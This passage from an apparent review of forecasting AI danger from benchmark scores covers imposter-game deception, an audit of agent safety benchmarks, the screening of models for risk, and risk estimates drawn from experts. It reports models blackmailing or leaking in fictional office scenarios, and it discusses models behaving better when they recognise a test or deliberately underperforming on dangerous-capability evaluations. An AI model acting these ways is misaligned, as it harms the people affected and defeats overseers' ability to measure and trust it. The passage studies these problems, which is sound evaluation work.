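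The best imposter, Gemini 3 Flash, won 70.8% of its imposter games, and the two weakest each won 36.5%. The correlation between a model's MASK honesty score and its win rate as an imposter was −0.16 (p = 0.61), which is in the expected direction. With only twelve models, however, the 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.45, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. Kimi K2.5 and a small Gemma model had similar honesty scores (58 and 55) but won 66.7% and 36.5% of their imposter games, respectively.

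The lack of a clear link makes sense if the two tests measure different things. MASK measures whether a model will lie when it could have told the truth. The rules of the game allow lying, so even a scrupulously honest model has no reason to avoid it.

Winning as an imposter also takes skills other than deception. Models that won more as imposters also won more as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71, so about half the variance in imposter wins is shared with success in the honest role. Both roles require navigating, choosing targets and following a discussion. Imposters made no kills in ten games when Ahn and colleagues gave them only a first-person view, without a map of where everyone was. A better measure of deceptive skill would be how much better a model does as an imposter than its crewmate results predict.

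Some failures show a lack of skill. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, once defended itself in a meeting by announcing that it was the imposter, and in other games it described its fake work as pretending. But more reasoning didn't always help. GPT-5-mini's imposter win rate fell from 58% to 21% over 24 games when it was set to a higher reasoning effort, because it kept waiting for a moment without witnesses while the crewmates finished their missions.

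### An audit of safety scores for agents

The largest test of whether capability and safety scores can predict misconduct comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?* They began with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. For capability they averaged standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge that involve no tools or planning. They also ran four safety benchmarks, of which three covered most of the models:

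| Benchmark | What the model does | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Reads records of other agents' actions | Telling dangerous records from harmless ones |
| InjecAgent | Uses tools whose output contains planted instructions | Ignoring those instructions |
| AgentHarm | Receives harmful tasks with several steps | Not completing them |

The fourth, AgentDojo, covered only five models, too few to be informative.

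Wang and colleagues then measured three outcomes that a developer might want to predict: success at customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaking in fictional office scenarios, and resistance to jailbreak prompts.

#### What knowledge predicted

Models with higher knowledge scores tended to complete more customer-service tasks (rank correlation 0.60 over 20 models) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaking (−0.44 over 21 models). The gap between the two correlations was large and remained after removing any one developer's models. However, the 95% interval for the second correlation ran from −0.85 to 0.09, which includes zero.

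Models varied widely. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%. Even blackmail and leaking correlated at only 0.54 across models, so how often a model blackmailed only moderately predicted how often it leaked.

None of the three safety benchmarks clearly improved forecasts of task success or of blackmail and leaking after controlling for the knowledge score. The share of harmless R-Judge records that a model recognised as harmless had the largest partial correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaking (0.37), but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

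AgentHarm predicted resistance to jailbreaks, with a partial correlation of 0.72 over 19 models, whereas the knowledge score hardly predicted it (0.08). This is the audit's clearest example of one score adding information beyond general knowledge. It is also the least surprising, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The result is less secure than it looks because two models had no AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90, the interval from resampling developers would have included zero.

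#### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Two of the benchmarks can give a poor model a good safety score. R-Judge's headline measure is F1, which combines the share of dangerous records a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A program that labels every record "unsafe" flags all the dangerous ones. Since 52.7% of the records are dangerous, its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69. This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models, all of which can tell dangerous records from safe ones to some degree.

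AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks, perhaps partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks. On R-Judge it correctly labelled only 4% of harmless records, the lowest share of any model.

#### The trade-off that disappeared

Across eighteen models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between recognising harmless records in R-Judge and safety in AgentHarm. In their first seven models the correlation had been −0.64, which seemed to show a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless activity.

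The first result was weak evidence. Even if two scores are unrelated, a sample of seven models will produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their eighteen models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower. The larger sample doesn't prove that the true correlation is zero either, because leaving out a single developer moved the measured correlation to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39.

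Another early finding weakened as more models were tested. The correlation between MMLU scores and recognising harmless records fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across twenty.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a relationship that exists. For the sample sizes in this section, the table gives the smallest correlation that a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting.

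| Study | Models | Smallest correlation likely to be detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, first models | 7 | 0.89 |
| Xu and colleagues | 9 | 0.82 |
| Ahn and colleagues | 12 | 0.73 |
| Wang and colleagues, common set | 18 | 0.62 |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 | 0.52 |
| Wang and colleagues, expanded set | 40 | 0.43 |

These figures assume that the models are independent, so the real thresholds are higher when several models come from one developer. With eighteen models, Wang and colleagues had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, even though a correlation of that size would be useful to a forecaster. Their null result is therefore weak evidence that a safety benchmark adds no information.

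Small samples also inflate significant correlations. With seven models, a correlation must be about 0.75 or more to be significant, so any significant result will look strong even if the true relationship is modest.

#### What happened when they added models

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues added 19 newer models to the analysis of blackmail and leaking. The correlation between these behaviours and knowledge scores weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 across all 40 models. Among the new models alone, it was 0.07, with 0.54 for the first batch of six and 0.01 for the second batch of thirteen.

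Before collecting the second batch, the researchers predicted that the correlation for the whole set would fall between −0.20 and 0.25, and it did. They also predicted that its 95% interval would exclude the original −0.44, but the interval ran from −0.54 to 0.22. The change could be due to chance, better safety training in newer models, or a first estimate that was too strong. The audit can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers also did not repeat the customer-service test, so they could not check whether the contrast with task success still held.

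The correlation between jailbreak resistance and knowledge instead rose from 0.08 to 0.34, though chance could explain this change too.

Differences between developers were more robust. o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek V3 in 19%, although the three models had roughly equal knowledge scores. After adjusting for knowledge, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in how models ranked on blackmail and leaking, and over half for jailbreaks. The direction of the relationship with capability also varied by developer. Among eight OpenAI models, those with more knowledge behaved better (a correlation of 0.59), while among five Qwen models they behaved worse (−0.90). Both groups are very small, so these correlations are uncertain.

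Knowing who developed a model may therefore be more useful to a forecaster than another capability score. But it doesn't help if the developer is new or has changed its training methods.

### Awareness of being tested

All these studies assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Developers' system cards from 2026 give reason to doubt this. They report that frontier models sometimes show signs of recognising an evaluation, and that a new model can show more of these signs than the one before it.

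If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured rate of deception is a mixture:

measured rate = q × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose three models each deceive in 40% of real situations and in 5% of the tests they recognise as tests. They differ only in q, the share of tests they recognise.

| Model | Tests recognised | Measured rate | Rate in real use |
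|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 36.5% | 40% |
| Medium | 50% | 22.5% | 40% |
| Strong | 90% | 8.5% | 40% |

In this example, greater capability makes the test less informative but does not change how honest the models are. A forecaster with these measurements would wrongly conclude that capability makes models more honest, and would predict that the next model will be even safer.

The usual safeguards, controlling for general capability and testing on held-out models, don't detect when a reasoning score predicts honesty only on tests. The score might track the ability to recognise tests more closely than a general index does. It would then improve forecasts of measured honesty even after the forecaster had controlled for general capability. The improvement would persist on held-out models, because they take the same recognisable tests, and would disappear only in real use.

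The bias can also make a model's measured rate of blackmail too high. The blackmail scenarios in Wang and colleagues' audit are fictional, and a model that takes one for a story might choose blackmail because it seems to fit the plot. A forecaster who doesn't know how a particular model reacts to a test can't correct the bias by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly on it. This would make a capable deceiver look like a weak one and hide the link between general capability and deceptive skill.

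Some test designers try to make their scenarios harder to recognise as tests. Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe", from which a model could infer that nobody would really read its answer. An experiment in DecepEval suggests that such cues could have a large effect. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of inducements to deceive in Claude Opus 5's tool tasks from one to four, the rate of deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, while outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many responses contained safety warnings, and the researchers think the added inducements made the attempt at manipulation obvious.

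The subtlest version of the task produced three times as much deception as the most obvious one, even though the model and its capability scores were the same. A model that notices manipulation hasn't necessarily recognised a test, since real users also try to manipulate models. Evaluators could study test recognition in the same way, by keeping a scenario's facts and incentives fixed and varying only how artificial it looks. If the model deceives more often as the scenario becomes more realistic, the rate from the artificial version is too low to use as a forecast.

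## Using predictions to decide which models to test or restrict

A developer can use a prediction of danger to decide which models need slow, expensive tests, to argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, or to estimate the risk in numbers, such as the expected yearly damage from ransomware.

Which errors matter depends on how the predictions are used. When a developer is choosing which models to test, a false alarm only wastes testers' time, and a miss may do little harm if someone later checks the models that were passed over. When the developer is arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous, false alarms don't undermine the argument, however many there are, but a single miss could mean releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. A numerical estimate of risk also requires accurate probabilities. A predictor that ranked every model correctly but doubled every probability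 of harm could still pick out the right models to test, but it would double the estimated damage.

### A screening example

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a predictor based on benchmark scores flags 90% of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the harmless ones (its specificity). It flags 90 of the dangerous models and clears the other 10. It also flags 90 of the 900 harmless models and clears 810. Half of the 180 models it flags are therefore harmless, and 10 of the 820 it clears, or 1.2%, are dangerous.

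This is good enough for choosing which models to test, because the developer runs 180 full evaluations instead of 1,000 and still tests 90% of the dangerous models. It is much weaker as a safety argument. If developers released 50 cleared models and the errors were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was dangerous.

The results also depend on how common dangerous models are:

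| Dangerous models among all models | False alarms among all alarms | Dangerous models among those cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |

A small, weak model probably belongs near the top of the table, while a frontier model close to its developer's danger threshold belongs nearer the bottom, where the predictor clearing a model is the weakest evidence that it is safe.

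The developer could flag more models by lowering the cut-off. If the scores of dangerous and harmless models follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 99% of the dangerous models would clear only about 60% of the harmless ones. If 10% of models are dangerous, 459 out of 1,000 would need full tests, and about 0.2% of the cleared models would be dangerous.

Showing that a predictor is this sensitive would be hard. Even if it caught every dangerous model, a forecaster would need to try it on 29 independent dangerous models to be 95% confident that its sensitivity was at least 90%, and on about 300 to be 95% confident that it was at least 99%. Any misses would not be random either, because a general index is most likely to miss a model trained hard on one dangerous skill.

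The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, suggests screening models in stages. A developer would first look at how much computation was used in training, then compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of a reference model to check for material changes in relevant capabilities. But the Forum warns that a single evaluation is unlikely to establish whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and that nobody yet knows exactly which combination of evidence would be enough.

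### Anthropic's internal index

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, early signs of the model's general capability led the company, for the first time, to hold a 24-hour alignment review before deploying an early version widely among its own staff. Anthropic's safety policy also requires the company to publish how a new model changes its risk analysis if it releases one that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report.

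The card also introduced a formal way to track capability over time, using Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The calculation covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and is meant to detect whether progress is accelerating. One of Anthropic's danger thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research well enough to compress two years of progress into one. If that were happening, the index should rise faster.

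To measure this, Anthropic uses only the models that set a new high on the index. It chooses one of them as a breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the index rose 10 points a year before the breakpoint and 20 points a year after it, the ratio would be 2. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models was the breakpoint. Progress had apparently sped up, but the measurement could not establish whether its rate had slightly less than doubled or more than quadrupled.

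There were few models to fit, and Anthropic also lacked hard tests. Most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which widened the error on the model's estimated capability. For example, a model should score 98% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty 40 points below the model's capability. If each question is simply right or wrong, about 14 such benchmarks would estimate the model's capability as precisely as one benchmark of the same length and matching difficulty.

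Anthropic estimated the error by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This procedure can't correct for a lack of hard tests, and it may make the intervals too narrow. A simple average would vary only half as much across random 80% samples as across completely new sets of benchmarks, although the index is more complicated than an average.

The slope also doesn't show why progress sped up. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, partly because research also needs computing power. Outsiders can't check the interviews because the details are confidential, although Anthropic gave some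 external reviewers more information.

By September, the acceleration looked temporary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 162.0 on the index, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. The two previous models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, scored 160.7 and 159.5, both within that interval. The interval extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it, probably because few tests are hard enough to rule out a higher score.

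Anthropic now thinks that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that raised the trend line without making it permanently steeper. A forecaster who had extended the steeper slope in April would probably have overestimated the September model.

Anthropic's most prominent restriction of the year was to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. It did so largely because of the model's hacking ability, not because of the index.

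### Low scores as evidence of safety

Anthropic also uses a test score as evidence that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the company's research staff. In the test, an internal one called CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to diagnose problems that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

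This argument holds only if the 85% figure is right and the test brings out the model's full ability. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, although Anthropic has the impression that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suspects that Mythos 5.1 stops investigating too early, but doubts that this affected its score much. Anthropic gives more weight to its daily experience with the model.

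A high score doesn't always lead a developer to place a model in a higher risk tier. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier for manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons for doubt, but a threshold gives outsiders little assurance if the developer can set it aside after seeing the score.

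METR's preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, quoted in Anthropic's card for the model, relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also ran three tests of its own. The model did especially well in a competition to speed up the training of a small language model, where feedback is quick and clear. It did worse than experts on the two tests that required the most judgement.

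METR suspects that AI research depends more on judgement than typical evaluations do. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. An average of all the scores could have hidden the weakness this conclusion depends on.

### Asking experts to convert scores into risk

To quantify risk, a forecaster needs to know how much more harm a higher score implies. Vaccaro and colleagues proposed estimating this by regression on data from experiments with human participants. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts instead.

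In their scenario, criminals use targeted phishing emails to get into a large company's systems, install malware, and steal data or money. The experts estimated only the chance that the criminals would succeed in developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI.

The researchers chose five hacking challenges from Cybench, which records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. For each challenge, the experts imagined an AI model that could solve that challenge but none harder, and estimated how likely the criminals would be to succeed with full access to the model. They had 15 minutes per challenge to write down an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups and revise it. The table gives the final estimates of the five experts who answered for every challenge.

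| Hardest challenge the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Group A thought the most capable model would nearly triple the criminals' chance of success, while Group B thought it would raise that chance by about half. The groups had the same information about the model but disagreed about what it implied, so more precise benchmark scores would not have settled the disagreement. Group A argued that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that real malware development involves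 many connected problems, which isolated challenges don't test.

The agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks, because the members had discussed their answers. One expert in Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on a challenge's difficulty and more on whether it resembled a real network. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates with each challenge, because the challenges came in order of difficulty. The sample was already small before Murray and colleagues excluded two people who had misunderstood the question.

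The most serious objection is that nobody has checked these estimates against outcomes. A check would require data on how often criminals succeed with and without a particular model, but criminals rarely disclose failed attempts.

#### Nine risk models

The same research programme later extended the method from one step to whole attacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate expected annual damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Errors in the factors also multiply, so if every factor were 50% too high, the total would be about five times the correct figure.

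Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine kinds of attack. They used results from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Nine human experts estimated the factors for one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five different experts.

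In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. When the researchers combined all the factors, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

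Some of the other results look like artefacts of the method. In two scenarios, current AI appeared to make attacks less damaging. The simulated experts said that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages.

The largest increase from current AI was for a phishing scenario, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The researchers assumed that hacking scores give some indication of such untested abilities, which in effect treats the scores as a measure of general capability. But among frontier models, general capability is a poor guide to persuasiveness.

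Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the numbers are mainly useful for showing where experts disagree. Numbers also make a forecast easier to disprove. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and actual damage does not change, something in the model is probably wrong. However, the mismatch could also arise because the estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and do not model in detail how defenders might respond.

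#### Replacing the experts with AI

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the malware study with panels of AI models. The two human groups' estimates had differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from Group A's by only 5.0 points, and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel's by 12.8. This agreement doesn't show that the panels were accurate, because they could share Group A's mistakes.

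The researchers also tested the panels against known scores by hiding one AI agent's Cybench score and having the panels predict it from the other agents' scores. The typical error was under 5 points, and the predictions of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 correlated at about 0.97 with the true scores. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell to −0.22, so the panels were evidently relying on prior information about the agents. Their stated ranges were also too narrow, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

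Success on this test is some reason to trust AI panels to predict benchmark scores, but much less reason to trust their estimates of how often criminals will succeed. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that their validation is only partial, because the quantities they most want to estimate can't be observed.

### Safety frameworks and the law

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A California law, SB-53, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

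Developers mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do rather than by its benchmark score. In the Frontier Model Forum's list of cyber thresholds, Anthropic's applies to a model that can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks. Google's refers to "sufficient uplift", and OpenAI's "High" level refers to removing the bottlenecks that stop attackers from operating on a larger scale. Someone has to judge what counts as significant or sufficient, so even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score would not be enough to determine whether a model will cross the threshold.

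Developers use ordinary subscores as part of the evidence. According to the Forum's list of benchmarks, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cite the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified for cyber risk. The Forum also suggests that companies link each threat they worry about to performance on particular benchmarks.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wanted each framework to contain measurable risk indicators, such as benchmark scores, and to state how effective the safeguards must be once an indicator reaches its threshold. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation, the area that covers these indicators, was 17%. A company that adopted all of the industry's best practices would have scored only 39% in this area, less than in any of the other three areas.

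Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit, a company can't work out how many dangerous models a screening rule can be allowed to miss, or how low to set the cut-off.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues did the review at SaferAI, which also produced the nine cyber risk models, and based their criteria on a framework that SaferAI researchers had helped to write. They also scored companies' written commitments, which can differ from what the companies do. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and has since revised its policy.

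The review recommends a safety margin below each threshold, in case a dangerous ability appears unexpectedly. The margin should be larger when forecasts are less accurate. If forecasts of a model's capability on an index like the ECI have a typical error of 4 points, a developer who wants to be 95% sure that the model will stay below a threshold needs a forecast at least 6.6 points below it. That is nearly six months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. This margin would have been too small for Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability was about 8 points above the trend.
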